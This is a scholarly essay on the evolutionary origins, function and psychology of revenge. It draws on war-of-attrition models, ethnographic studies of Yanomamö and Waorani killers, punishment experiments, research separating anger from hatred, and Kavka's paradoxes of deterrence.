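Wiegman, in *Payback without Bookkeeping*, agrees that selection produced the urge to retaliate but thinks it is much older than this theory allows. To keep track of welfare tradeoff ratios, an animal has to tell deliberate harm from accidents, and only a handful of species besides humans have shown they can. If revenge depended on this ability, it would be no older than the primates. Yet rats do something like it. A male rat will attack a strange male that enters his territory, even if the resident has never fought before. If the intruder can't escape, the attacks can continue for almost an hour, long after the intruder has stopped doing anything but defend himself.

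Wiegman doubts that these later attacks are for deterrence. The intruder already wants to flee, and a rat that has lost one fight is more likely to lose the next. The cage weakens the example, though, because in the wild the intruder would normally run and the fight would end. An urge to attack that stops only when the enemy has gone might still deter well where enemies can leave.

Wiegman's alternative uses a model biologists call the war of attrition. Two equally strong animals want something worth 10 units to each. Fighting harms both more the longer it lasts, and whoever gives up first loses. No fixed stopping time is stable, because some other stopping time always does better against it. The stable strategy is to choose a stopping time at random, from a range in which fighting until the chosen time would do 10 units of harm on average. Each animal then wins half its fights, but the average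 harm it suffers equals the average value of what it wins, so it gains nothing overall.

If the animals tossed a coin instead, each would get 5 on average and nobody would fight. Ownership can replace the coin, since any animal will be the owner in about half its disputes. Whichever animal got there first keeps the prize, and the latecomer leaves.

This rule survives only if owners fight when someone breaks it. If they gave way, an animal that always fought would get 10 every time while the others averaged 5. If owners fight as hard as they would without the rule, an intruder that persists gains nothing on average. Owners that had to learn from experience whether fighting was worthwhile would enforce the rule less reliably, so Wiegman thinks selection favoured an unlearned urge to attack. He adds that the average losses from the fight equal the value of the prize, which may be where the idea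 of "paying back" a wrong comes from.

Wiegman argues that the urge for revenge originally evolved because it kept rule-breaking from spreading through a population, not because it protected the individual who had it. He notes that instead of a rule that newcomers respect ownership, a population could equally well adopt one that owners give way to newcomers. Newcomers would then have to fight owners who refused, which would protect nobody's possessions. The urge would still resemble a deterrent, because it would make breaking the rule unprofitable. Wiegman also allows that selection may later have adapted the urge to protect individuals.

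The two theories differ more clearly over what triggers anger. If Wiegman is right, any disappointed expectation might trigger it, and people take account of intentions only because their other mental abilities shape what they expect. Infants get angry when an expected reward fails to arrive, even when nobody's regard for them seems to be at issue, which supports his account of how anger began. Adults might still have acquired something closer to the system that McCullough and colleagues describe.

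In a commentary published with the article by McCullough and colleagues, Andrew Dellis and David Spurrett doubt that revenge needs a mechanism of its own. They suggest that a general tendency to return good for good and harm for harm would explain the same facts. As a test, they propose looking for people who, because of brain damage or a genetic difference, can repay kindness but not injury, or the reverse. Such cases would favour a separate revenge system.

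They also object that a ratio doesn't determine how much revenge is enough. Someone willing to pay one dollar to make an enemy lose ten should, by the ratio alone, also be willing to pay a million to make him lose ten million. Ancient laws instead set definite penalties, such as an eye for an eye. McCullough and colleagues could answer that revenge has to be large enough to deter, so the offender must lose more than he gained. But this answer doesn't explain why so many legal codes match the penalty to the victim's injury.

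Filippo Aureli and Colleen Schaffner, who study conflict among animals, note in another commentary that monkeys take revenge too, sometimes on the aggressor's relatives. They suggest that an animal's feelings towards another, built up over many encounters, could guide revenge and reconciliation without any calculation about the future.

### Feuds, honour and the police

A behaviour found everywhere may have evolved, or people may have arrived at it separately as a solution to the same problem. McCullough and colleagues report that Karen Ericksen and Heather Horton examined records of 186 societies and found, in 90% of them, clear signs that relatives or individuals avenged attacks or that the law had forbidden them to do so. Martin Daly and Margo Wilson found blood feuds, capital punishment or at least an expressed desire for blood revenge in 57 of 60 societies. These criteria are generous,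 but the findings make it unlikely that revenge is the invention of a few violent cultures.

Revenge accounts for as few as 8% of killings in some societies and as many as 45% in others. Ericksen and Horton found that individuals usually avenged themselves in foraging societies, that kin groups took over in tribes, and that courts replaced both as outside powers imposed the rule of law. In St. Louis, Missouri, retaliatory killings were most frequent in the poorest neighbourhoods and very rare in the least deprived ones. Other studies find that cultures of honour, in which a man must answer even small insults with violence, occur where people regard public authorities as weak, as in herding societies around the Mediterranean.

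This is what one would expect if revenge substituted for the police. But people could also reach that result by reasoning, or by copying neighbours who had done well. The St. Louis figures may partly reflect higher rates of every kind of violence in poor neighbourhoods.

The popularity of revenge also doesn't show that it protects anyone. Under what the sociologist Elijah Anderson called the "code of the street", young people in some American cities are expected to answer disrespect with violence. Eric Stewart, Christopher Schreck and Ronald Simons found in 2006 that Black American adolescents who adopted the code became victims of violence more often, even after allowing for how dangerous their neighbourhoods were. Some may have adopted it because they already expected trouble, but a successful deterrent should have made them victims less often.

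The anthropologist Stephen Beckerman, in another commentary on McCullough and colleagues, describes how revenge can also serve to end a quarrel. Many peoples speak of vengeance as the repayment of a debt. Between clans that intermarry, elaborate rules may specify who must take revenge, on whom, and how. Once the injuries balance, the two sides resume peaceful relations, and some seal the peace by giving a daughter of the killer's family in marriage to the victim's. Violent revenge is forbidden within a family, while revenge against strangers may have no limit. These differences fit the prediction about valuable relationships. But the rules look more like a way to end quarrels than to deter people from starting them, and what the avenger does depends on custom as much as on anger.

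### Whether killers leave more descendants

The best-known evidence that avengers prosper comes from the Yanomamö, who live in the forest on the border of Venezuela and Brazil. Chagnon (1988), in *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population*, reported on 12 villages in a region he had studied for 23 years. Violence caused about 30% of adult men's deaths there, and people most often gave an earlier killing as the reason for a raid. A man who has killed goes through a ritual purification and becomes known as *unokai*. Chagnon compared the 137 living unokais with 243 other men.

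| Age | Unokais | Wives each | Children each | Other men | Wives each | Children each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 78 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 25–30 | 14 | 0.93 | 1.57 | 58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 31–40 | 43 | 1.14 | 2.83 | 61 | 0.97 | 2.02 |
| Over 40 | 75 | 2.09 | 6.99 | 46 | 1.17 | 4.19 |
| All | 137 | 1.63 | 4.91 | 243 | 0.63 | 1.59 |

Across all ages, killers averaged three times as many children as other men, mostly because they were older. More than half the killers were over 40, compared with fewer than a fifth of the others. If the other men had had the same age distribution as the killers, they would have averaged about 3.0 children on these figures. The killers would still have had about 1.6 times as many, which is a large difference.

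Revenge may not be why the unokai, men who had killed, had more wives and children. Every headman in the study was unokai, and headmen usually have several wives and many relatives to support them. A man also becomes unokai if he is one of several raiders who shoot the same victim, and some of the killings were over sexual jealousy inside a village. Chagnon checked whether killers simply came from bigger families and found they didn't, since the three largest descent groups contained 49.4% of the people and 48.9% of the killers.

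He also considered whether many would-be killers had died young and left few children, which a comparison of living men would miss. Most recent victims were women or men under 30, so he thought few of them had been unokais. But he didn't have the men's histories, and counting unokais among the dead would miss young men who died on their first raid, before they could become unokais.

The killers' extra children came mainly from having more wives. Chagnon suggested that killers seized some women by force and that other families preferred such men when they arranged marriages. *History Explanation and War among the Yanomami* (2015), a response to Chagnon's later work, cites the Yanomami leader Davi Kopenawa, who says that his people go to war only for revenge and not to capture women, though raiders may take captives. His claim is about motives, and men who fight only for revenge may still end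 up with more wives. If that is why they have more children, selection could favour vengeful men even if they deterred nobody.

Chagnon's data also bear directly on deterrence. If killers frighten off enemies, they should lose fewer close relatives to violence, but they had lost about as many as other men. Chagnon argued that this doesn't settle the matter, because some of a killer's relatives live in distant villages where he can't protect them, and those who live with him are safer even if they have never killed anyone. A fair test would therefore compare whole groups. His only evidence for that comparison was his own observations of particular villages and what the Yanomamö told him, which was that enemies attack a group less often if it is known for swift retaliation.

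In January 1965, raiders killed the headman of a village of about 75 people. For about a year his people were too demoralized to retaliate, and they took refuge with neighbouring groups. The neighbours' men seduced their women and carried some off, correctly expecting no resistance. The village recovered its independence only after it began a series of revenge raids. The deterrence theory predicts this pattern, though this is a single case. Ten years after the headman's death, the village was still raiding his killers, who by then lived nearly four days' walk away.

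Among the Waorani of Ecuador, vengeful men had less reproductive success. For *Life histories, blood revenge, and reproductive success among the Waorani of Ecuador*, Beckerman, Erickson and colleagues (2009) interviewed 121 elders and reconstructed the raiding histories of 95 warriors. According to Penn State's summary, *Warriors do not always get the girl*, more aggressive men had no more wives or children than milder ones, and fewer of their children survived to reproductive age. Their wives and children lived no longer either, so any protection their aggression provided didn't benefit their own families more than others'.

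Beckerman and colleagues think the timing of revenge may explain the contrast. Yanomamö wars had peaceful intervals in which a warrior could marry and raise children. The Waorani allowed no such pauses and might start killing again over something that had happened in their grandparents' time. Only about 500 Waorani remained when they first had peaceful contact with outsiders in 1958. According to Live Science's *Lessons from Earth's Most Murderous People*, other Waorani had killed almost half the population.

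A few men may have strongly affected these results. *When cooperation begets cooperation* reports that two men took part in or provoked the vast majority of Waorani raids, until their enemies killed them in revenge. It is therefore safer to conclude that the men who raided most had no reproductive advantage, as the School for Advanced Research's *Waorani Warfare* puts it, than to conclude that raiding reduced the number of their descendants.

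Violence can also benefit the attacker when it isn't revenge. In *Warfare and reproductive success in a tribal population*, Glowacki and Wrangham studied 120 men among the Nyangatom, East African herders who raid their neighbours mainly for livestock. Among the 91 younger men, those who raided more had no more wives or children than those who raided less. Among the 29 elders, the 11 whom others remembered as prolific raiders had more of both. A marriage costs a man's family at least 30 cattle, and a young raider usually has to give the animals he captures to older relatives, who may help him pay for a wife years later. A researcher who had counted only fighting and children could easily have mistaken this for evidence that revenge benefits those who take it.

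*Subsistence strategy mediates ecological drivers of human violence* describes another possibility, that a man who joins dangerous raids shows his quality to potential allies and wives as well as to rivals. Deterrence would then be one of several benefits, and researchers can't tell which mattered most by counting a man's children.

### Punishment and counter-punishment in the laboratory

Experiments can separate deterrence from these other benefits, because the experimenter decides who can punish and what they lose by doing so. McCullough and colleagues review many of them. When one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept it, the first gives away about 28% on average. When the other can reject the offer, so that neither gets anything, the average offer rises to about 40%. In a 1977 experiment, men who had received insulting criticism of an essay could give the critic electric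 shocks, which were fake. Those who expected to change places with him afterwards chose weaker shocks.

The most useful evidence may come from the sociologist Linda Molm, who analysed five studies in which pairs of people could reward or punish each other 250 times. Pairs who punished in response to a punishment or a withheld reward went on to reward each other more. Within a pair, the person who retaliated more consistently received more rewards. Punishment that didn't depend on what the other person had done was associated with fewer rewards. So retaliation can improve a partner's behaviour, at least when the two keep dealing with each other and both can see what provoked it.

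In a public goods game, each member of a group can keep money or put it into a common pool, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. People often pay to punish those who contribute little, and contributions then rise. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found in 2002 that people punished even when the groups changed after every round, so that a punisher would not benefit from the offender's improvement. Fehr and Gächter called this altruistic punishment, but McCullough and colleagues think it may be ordinary revenge, set off by a personal loss. In an experiment that supports them, 90% of people punished nobody outside their own group, and on average people spent about seven times as much on punishing low contributors inside their group as on punishing those outside it.

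But in most such games the person punished can't hit back. Nikos Nikiforakis, in *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games* (2008), let players do so, and they retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups in which nobody could punish. Outside the laboratory, offenders can nearly always hit back, so the earlier experiments probably overstate how effective punishment is.

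Anna Dreber and colleagues, in *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), studied pairs who met repeatedly and could cooperate, defect, or pay to make the other lose a larger amount. The option to punish increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the people who earned most used it least. This doesn't prove that punishing lowered earnings, since someone with an uncooperative partner earns less and also has more to punish. The top earners tended to answer defection by defecting themselves. McCullough and colleagues count withholding benefits as revenge, so by their definition the top earners did take revenge, but without paying extra for it. The experiment counts against retaliation that requires an extra sacrifice, which is the kind a vengeful disposition is supposed to explain.

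### What would show that revenge is for deterrence

Revenge could be useful as a deterrent without having evolved for that purpose, just as a barking dog may keep burglars away even if its owner bought it for company. To show that revenge evolved because it deterred, researchers would need evidence that it is well designed for deterrence in ways that the rival theories don't predict.

One way to test whether revenge evolved to deter would be to tell victims whether the offender could harm them again and whether others would hear of the punishment, then let them choose a punishment. The wrong and how much the offender deserves would stay the same. If deterrence is the function, the desire to punish should fall when neither the offender nor anyone else could learn from the punishment, and rise again when others would hear of it. We would have no reason to expect this pattern from a simple urge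 to enforce rules or to repay harm with harm. The result would not be conclusive, because people may have learned from experience when revenge is useful. The evidence would be stronger if young children and people from very different societies showed the same pattern without experience of the particular situation.

Researchers would also need to find that avengers in small societies without police suffer fewer attacks than similar people who let wrongs pass, and that this benefit outweighs the drawbacks of revenge, including the attacks it provokes. Since relatives share the protection, the comparison would have to cover groups as well as individuals. Chagnon's demoralized village suggests what such evidence might look like, but researchers would need to study many villages and rule out the possibility that weakness explains both why some groups fail to retaliate and why they are attacked.

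The existing evidence supports only the claims that retaliation sometimes deters and that people are sensitive to several things that would matter if deterrence were its purpose. It hasn't ruled out that revenge began as an older urge, which deterrence and culture later reshaped.

Even if deterrence is the function of revenge, selection may have favoured a vengeful disposition that makes no one's life better today. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and a person may care about quite different things. Pat Barclay, in another commentary on McCullough and colleagues, points out that people misjudge their own strength and other people's intentions, so a disposition that benefits people on average will still produce many acts of revenge that don't. Circumstances have also changed since the disposition evolved. Desire for revenge plays a part in 10–20% of homicides worldwide, many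 of them in countries where the killer could have called the police and will now go to prison.

The strongest evidence that vengeful men left more children comes from the Yanomamö, among whom nearly 70% of people aged 40 or over had lost a close relative to violence. In 1987 a young Yanomamö man told Chagnon that he had learned about police and laws while training as a nurse in the territorial capital. He had asked the governor to send police and laws to his people so that they could stop taking revenge on each other and no longer live in fear.

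## What avengers want, as distinct from what revenge is for

Even if selection favoured revenge because it deterred attacks, an avenger's own motive may have nothing to do with deterrence. Function and motive often differ. Selection presumably favoured a liking for sweet food because sugar provides energy, but a child who takes a second biscuit just wants something sweet.

When the woman holding the militia commander reflects on revenge, she is examining what she wants, not what selection favoured. If she wants him to suffer for what he did to her brother, the staged films won't satisfy her, even if people have such desires only because revenge protected their ancestors. Learning where the desire came from might change how she feels about it, but it wouldn't show that she had wanted deterrence all along.

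McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak argue that selection could produce a deterrent by making people want wrongdoers to suffer, whether or not they think about what the suffering will prevent. They say that the objection that avengers would care more about prevention if revenge were for deterrence confuses the function of revenge with the avenger's motive. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) cites studies that can seem to support the objection, in which people's choice of punishment for hypothetical crimes depended more on how serious the crime was than on how likely further crimes were.

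The commitment problem even gives a reason to expect avengers to ignore deterrence, since the herder's threat was believable only if she wanted revenge for its own sake. But they might instead ignore it because revenge evolved for some other reason, so the reply answers the objection without adding support for the theory.

### Punishing in secret

Punishment usually hurts the offender and makes him aware that he did wrong, so it can satisfy someone who wants to deter him or someone who just wants him worse off. Crockett and colleagues separated these motives by letting people punish an offender who would never know he had been punished.

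The experimenters recruited 111 young men in Zurich as punishers. In each game, the punisher and a bystander had 5 Swiss francs each and could entrust the money to a third player, the trustee. The experimenters multiplied the entrusted money by a whole number from 2 to 6. The trustee then chose whether to return none, a quarter or half of it to one of the two players, while a computer decided what the other got back. Finally, the punisher received another 5 francs and could spend any part of it to punish the trustee, who lost 0.20 francs for every 0.10 spent.

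In half the games, the trustee would receive a letter saying whether the punisher had punished him and by how much. In the other half he would not be told, and he couldn't work it out from his payment because he didn't know how much money he had started with or how much the computer had returned. The punishers had to pass a quiz showing that they understood this. Each made 54 decisions about different people, and the experimenters carried out one, chosen at random.

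Even in secret, the punishers punished more often, and spent more on it, when a trustee returned nothing than when he returned a fair share. Crockett and colleagues report the effect of the trustee's fairness as Cohen's *d*, for which 0.5 is conventionally medium and 0.8 large. When victims punished in secret, the effect was 0.61 on how often they punished and 0.74 on how much they spent. When the trustee would find out, the effects were 1.08 and 0.99.

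To check whether punishers simply dislike seeing someone else end up richer, Crockett and colleagues included games in which a computer made the trustee's decisions. When punishment was secret, victims punished less if the computer had kept their money than if the trustee had chosen to keep it (*d* of about 0.6). So they were paying partly to make someone worse off because he had wronged them, which is revenge in the ordinary sense.

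Punishers also acted in secret against trustees who had cheated the bystander, which is closer to retribution, but this effect was weaker. Fairness had an effect of 0.56 on how often they punished, and its effect of 0.47 on how much they spent narrowly missed statistical significance. Being the victim increased people's desire to make the trustee worse off, but not the extra punishment they imposed when he would find out.

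The punishers may have carried over habits from ordinary life, where people often discover who has harmed them. That might explain how their desire to punish arose, but they still spent money on a punishment they knew would teach the trustee nothing. The sums were small, though, and most of the punishers were young, so the experiment can't show how much people in general would give up for revenge after a serious wrong.

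The punishers described themselves differently. On a five-point scale, they rated deterrence 3.06 on average as a motive and retribution only 1.75. Those who rated deterrence higher tended to spend more on punishment when the trustee would find out (a correlation of 0.42), but ratings of retribution were unrelated to how much people punished in secret (0.02). The punishers may not have known their own motives, or may have been embarrassed by them. Someone who says she wants an enemy punished only as a warning to others may be wrong about herself, and reflection would have to correct that too.

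### Wanting the offender to know why

People who punish more when the offender will find out may want to deter him, make him feel the loss, or make him understand what he did. Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020) tried to distinguish these motives in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*

In a preliminary survey, 194 people imagined that a partner had given them 85% of the work on a shared job for the same pay. They could cut the partner's one-dollar bonus and choose what to tell him. 87% cut it, and 63% of those who did also chose a message explaining that he had been unfair. Only 8% chose to tell him that he had lost money without saying why.

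For the main experiment, Molnar and colleagues recruited 1,959 people online and paired them. One member of each pair divided 50 small tasks between them and had to give the other either 40 or 45. The recipients didn't know that their partners had no fairer option, so they all believed their partners had treated them badly. Each recipient could then leave the partner's one-dollar bonus alone, take 50 cents from it or take 90. A partner who lost 90 cents would never learn that the bonus had been larger. The recipient's group determined what a partner who lost 50 cents would learn. The table shows the choices of the 805 recipients in the final analysis.

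| What the partner learned if he lost 50 cents | Took nothing | Took 50 cents | Took 90 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37% | 20% | 43% |
| That he had lost it | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| That he had lost it for being unfair | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| That his partner had decided to take it because he was unfair | 32% | 34% | 34% |

Being able to give a reason raised the share of people who chose the milder punishment from 20% to 41%. The share who took nothing hardly changed, so nearly all of the increase came from people who would otherwise have taken 90 cents. Some avengers therefore accept a smaller punishment if the offender will know what it is for.

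Telling the partner only that he had lost money made less difference. The rise from 20% to 26% was not statistically significant. Molnar and colleagues conclude that few people want an offender to suffer for its own sake, which goes somewhat further than the data support. Given the margin of error, the true rise could be as large as 15 percentage points. Making the partner feel his loss also meant letting him keep another 40 cents, so a recipient who wanted him both poorer and unhappy might still have taken the 90 cents.

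The recipients thought that a partner who lost 50 cents would feel about equally bad whether or not he knew the reason, so they probably didn't prefer explained punishments in order to hurt him more. Those who thought an explained punishment would make him treat others better chose it more often, but allowing for this reduced the effect of the explanation only from 15 percentage points to 12.4. The recipients gave these opinions after choosing, however, and may have adjusted them to fit their choices.

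Whether the partner knew who had punished him seems to have mattered less. Fewer people chose the milder punishment when the message revealed that the recipient had decided on it, but this difference could be due to chance. MacLachlan thinks an avenger wants the offender to understand that she is the one making him suffer. In this experiment, many people were content for the partner to know why he was being punished without knowing who had decided it. But they were angry at a stranger over a few minutes' work, and a sister who has spent ten years hunting her brother's killer may care much more that he knows it was her.

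Crockett and colleagues found a clear desire for retribution and Molnar and colleagues found hardly any, but the results are compatible because they use the word differently. Crockett and colleagues mean wanting a wrongdoer to be worse off, as he is after a secret punishment that he never feels. Molnar and colleagues mean wanting him to feel bad, and they classify the desire to leave him with less money as a concern for fair shares. In their experiment, 63% of the recipients whose partners would learn nothing took money anyway, much as the men in Zurich did. Many people want an offender to be worse off even if he never knows, and many also want him to know why. The evidence that they also want him to feel pain is weaker.

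Other experiments suggest that people enjoy an offender's pain. A Russian press report, Rambler's *Психологи выяснили, почему люди испытывают злорадство*, describes a study at the University of Würzburg in which people played a reaction game against supposed fellow students. The loser of each round heard an unpleasant noise. When an aggressive opponent looked hurt, sensors on the player's face detected the muscle movements of a genuine smile. They detected no such smile when he stayed calm, and players frowned when a friendly opponent was in pain. But Molnar and colleagues were measuring what people would give up for revenge, and someone can enjoy seeing an offender in pain without being willing to give up anything for it.

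In *What stops revenge taking?*, Eder, Mitschke and Gollwitzer (2020) used a similar game to study how an opponent's visible emotions affect revenge. According to the German science news service idw, people who saw their opponent in pain punished him less afterwards. They may have got what they wanted, or begun to pity him. The first explanation would mean that their desire for revenge had a limit, at least where the injury was only a loud noise.

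Of these desires, wanting the offender to understand why he is being punished fits the deterrence theory best, because he is more likely to behave better if he connects the punishment with what he did. But avengers can want this without caring how he behaves later. Molnar and colleagues point out that in films and novels, the hero often explains himself to a villain who is about to die.

### Compensation and a penalty on top

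People seem to want an offender's punishment both to make up for the victim's loss and to discourage him from offending again. *Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns in a Small-Scale Society*, published in *Psychological Science* in 2026, reports four experiments with 600 adults in the United States and 74 Mentawai, who grow crops in Indonesia and have no central political authority. The participants wanted offenders to repay victims with the same kind of thing they had lost. They also wanted a harsher punishment when the victim had suffered more, even if the offender had gained no more. They wanted a further penalty on top of repayment, and a larger one if the offender had acted on purpose or had done it before. *Why humans punish* (Petrova, 2026) describes this as a dual desire to compensate victims and prevent future harm.

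Suppose two raiders each steal a goat, and each goat is worth 10 to the raider who takes it. One victim loses 10, while the other depends on her goat for milk and loses 30. If the raiders are sure to pay, any payment over 10 makes either theft unprofitable. People who want the second raider to pay 30 plus a penalty must care about more than making theft unprofitable.

This doesn't show that revenge evolved for something other than deterrence. McCullough and colleagues' theory predicts that the second raider's victim should be angrier, because he showed less regard for her by making her lose three times as much for the same gain. Their theory less easily explains why she would want repayment in kind, since a raider could lose just as much in some other way. A desire for compensation explains this easily, and it may also explain why so many legal codes match the penalty to the victim's injury.

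The participants may have learned this pattern from their own institutions. In an account on Springer Nature Communities, an anthropologist describes collecting 444 cases of wrongdoing among the Mentawai. Most ended with a payment called *tulou*, which the Mentawai divide into a replacement for the damage and an additional penalty. Americans know a similar division between damages and fines. The customs could also have grown out of the desires. Singh and his co-authors propose that punishments in small societies serve to restore cooperation between offender and victim.

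The woman's loss is harder to compensate, because no payment from the commander could replace her brother. Someone who wanted compensation above all might accept money or a public confession instead, or might feel that no payment could be enough.

### Whether revenge satisfies

Many people who want revenge never take it, so they don't find out how it feels. *The Psychosocial and Contextual Predictors of Revenge Desire and Attitudes*, a review of research on crime victims, cites a study in which 64% of students had wanted revenge, 19% had acted on the desire and 1.6% had used physical violence.

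In three studies reported in *The paradoxical consequences of revenge* (2008), Kevin Carlsmith, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert found that people expected to feel better after punishing an offender, but in at least some cases felt worse. One reason was that punishers kept thinking about the offender, while people who hadn't punished him moved on.

Later evidence links revenge more clearly to positive feelings than to negative ones. *Sweet or Bitter?*, by Dyduch-Hazar and Kjaervik, combined 98 samples from 53 manuscripts, with 14,238 participants. Revenge correlated with positive feelings at 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.25). Its correlation with negative feelings was 0.06, and the confidence interval included zero (−0.06 to 0.17). Revenge was linked to negative feelings only in studies that weren't preregistered, which makes it less likely that revenge generally feels bad.

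A correlation of 0.19 is small, accounting for less than 4% of the variation in how good people felt. The pleasure also peaked during the act and soon faded. This may partly reconcile the meta-analysis with Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert, because an avenger can enjoy striking back and later brood about the person she struck. People can also have both kinds of feeling at once. ScienceBlog's *Make no mistake, revenge is (bitter)sweet, study confirms* quotes the psychologist Fade Eadeh as finding revenge neither bitter nor sweet, "but both".

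Enjoying revenge doesn't necessarily end the quarrel. *The pleasure of revenge predicts both vengeful and benevolent motivations* (Dyduch-Hazar, Mroziński and Golec de Zavala, 2024) reports three studies with 860 people, in which people felt better after revenge. Those who enjoyed it more were more inclined to take further revenge on the same person, but also more inclined to be kind to that person. Some avengers may feel that they are now even, while others may come to want more revenge.

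Most of this evidence concerns minor wrongs. The El País article *Venganza y placer* reports that the Würzburg meta-analysis concentrated on small acts of retaliation in everyday conflicts, and that some participants took out their frustration on voodoo dolls. This is a weak basis for predicting how the woman will feel about the commander after ten years of war.

How revenge feels also doesn't determine why people want it. A mother who wants her son to recover from an illness will be happy if he does, but she wants his recovery and not just the happiness. An avenger may likewise enjoy her enemy's punishment because she wanted it for another reason. Learning that the pleasure is slight and brief would weaken her desire if she wanted only the pleasure, but if she thinks she owes the punishment to her brother, she could accept everything these studies found and still take revenge.

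### Anger and hatred

Some avengers want to change how an offender treats them, and others want to be rid of him. In *Revenge can be more fully understood by making distinctions*, a commentary on McCullough and colleagues, Sell (2012) accepts that revenge taken in anger is designed to discourage people from harming the avenger. He adds that revenge taken out of hatred is different, and that researchers had barely explored it. In *The Neutralization Theory of Hatred*, Sell, Scrivner and colleagues (2024) argue that hatred is a distinct emotion with its own triggers, not an extreme form of anger.

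On this view, anger is a way of bargaining. It arises when someone gives too little weight to the angry person's interests, and pushes her to confront him until he gives them more. Hatred arises when someone's very existence seems harmful to her, which makes bargaining pointless. Suppose a neighbour does a herder 5 worth of damage every year because he benefits from her poverty. If she can't frighten him into stopping, anger gains her nothing, but driving him out of the valley saves her 5 a year.

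Mitchell Landers and colleagues tested the distinction between anger and hatred in a study published in *Evolution and Human Behavior*. As Gazeta.ru describes it, they asked 725 people in the United States and Britain to think either of someone who had made them very angry but whom they didn't hate, or of the person they hated most, and then to rate what they would like to do. Angry participants wanted to talk, explain their position and get an apology. Those who thought of someone they hated wanted to avoid that person for good, deprive them of resources or hurt them. The pattern was the same in both countries. Participants wanted to bargain more when their anger was more intense, and were less willing to talk when their hatred was more intense.

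The instructions may account for part of this difference. When people think of someone they are angry with but don't hate, they are likely to pick a friend, a relative or a colleague, and they have more to gain from making up with that person than with someone they hate. The researchers could reply that this is why the two emotions exist, but a study that compares such different relationships can't easily separate the effect of the emotion from that of the relationship. The study also relied on participants' reports of what they wanted, and the men in Zurich show that such reports aren't always accurate.

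If the distinction between anger and hatred is right, the deterrence account describes anger. Deterrence works only on someone who can choose differently and knows what will happen if he doesn't. Someone who hates him would prevent harm by making him unable to do it, whatever he expects. A poisoner who kills her enemy in his sleep has made herself safer from him without deterring him. Her reputation may frighten other people, but a man who believes she will destroy him whatever he does has no reason to behave better.

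The wish to tell an offender why he is being punished fits anger well. Some people in Molnar and colleagues' preliminary survey took the whole bonus and sent no message, and one wrote that the partner "does not deserve an explanation". This looks more like hatred, though an unfair share of some addition problems is a small wrong to hate someone for. The secret punishers in Zurich seem to have wanted a wrongdoer to be worse off, whether or not that protected anyone. Their punishment fits neither anger nor hatred, since a trustee who never learns of it can't change his behaviour in response, and losing a few francs doesn't make him less dangerous.

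Anger and hatred also differ in what might end them. An apology gives an angry person some of what she is bargaining for, but Hidden Brain reports that apologizing to someone who hates you may backfire, because she doesn't want to repair the relationship. If the woman is angry with the commander, she might let him go once he admits what he did to her brother and she believes he means it. If she hates him, a confession may not move her. The purpose of her hatred would be to stop him from harming her, and his stroke has already done that, but she may go on hating him.

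## Whether it is rational to carry out a threat that has failed

An angry herder strikes back because she wants to. But suppose she is calm and cares only about her goods. She sincerely threatened to strike, the raider took goods worth 10 anyway, and nobody will hear what she does next. She ends up 14 poorer if she strikes and 10 poorer if she stays home.

If someone whose threat has failed judges each act separately, she should stay at home rather than retaliate. But the threat was worth making if it was likely to work, and she couldn't have made it sincerely without meaning to carry it out. Philosophers disagree about whether this gives her any reason to strike now.

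### Kavka's three paradoxes

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would punish the leaders responsible, but it would also kill millions of innocent people and might spread enough fallout to destroy the human race. Kavka called this a "special deterrent situation". Someone is in one if he correctly and reasonably believes four things:

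- To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, he probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it happens.
- This intention would very probably prevent the offence.
- Both harms are very large, and the one he threatens is about as large as the offence or smaller.
- If the offence happened anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

In the situation Kavka defines, the person making the threat has to really intend to carry it out because a bluff would probably fail. Spies might discover a government's bluff, for example, or a shrewd enemy might see through a poor liar. Kavka thought bluffing usually has a good chance of working, so few real cases meet his definition.

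He also assumed that when a catastrophe and serious injustice are at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected results, as long as this involves at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. He derived three paradoxes from this.

The first paradox is that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. We usually judge an intention by the act intended. If a man fails to commit a murder only because his victim has a heart attack first, he seems as bad as a murderer. Kavka replied that most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to, while a deterrent intention also changes what other people do. If it succeeds, the intended act never happens. The person who forms the intention may have no desire to retaliate.

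The second is that a rational and morally good person can't form this intention, even though forming it would be right and other people can do it. Someone who rationally intends to do something is disposed to do it because of the reasons he sees for doing it. A good person sees conclusive reasons against retaliating, so if he vows to retaliate, he has only tried to form the intention. A vengeful person, who wants to punish serious wrongs whatever this does to others, can form it easily.

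The third is that a good person may therefore have a duty to corrupt himself, perhaps by going through a re-education programme that leaves him caring more about retribution than about innocent lives. Kavka added that someone who is already partly corrupt may do wrong by reforming, if that would remove the intention that prevents the attack. So a vengeful person who decides on reflection that her vengefulness is a vice may still have a duty to keep it as long as it protects people.

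The herder's strike would harm only the raider and herself, so she needn't worry about innocent victims. But she still has to ask whether she can intend to do something she expects to have no reason to do.

### The toxin puzzle

Kavka posed this question in 1983 in a form that involves no enemy, and Gauthier retells the puzzle in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). A scholar will pay you a million dollars at midnight if he believes that you intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The scholar is so good at reading intentions that you will probably get the money only if you do intend to drink. Whether you actually drink in the morning makes no difference to the payment.

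By eight o'clock you either have the money or you don't, and drinking would only make you ill for a day. Kavka thought that drinking could not be rational. If you know this at midnight and expect to act rationally, you can't intend to drink, so you don't get the million dollars, even though you would happily have been ill for a day to get it.

Gauthier thinks a rational person would drink the toxin. He imagines that you could spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight. If the scholar accepted this as evidence that you intended to drink it, a million dollars would be well worth the bad night and the day's illness. Deciding to drink the toxin, and then drinking it, would get you the same money without the bad night, so Gauthier concludes that this is the better way to get it.

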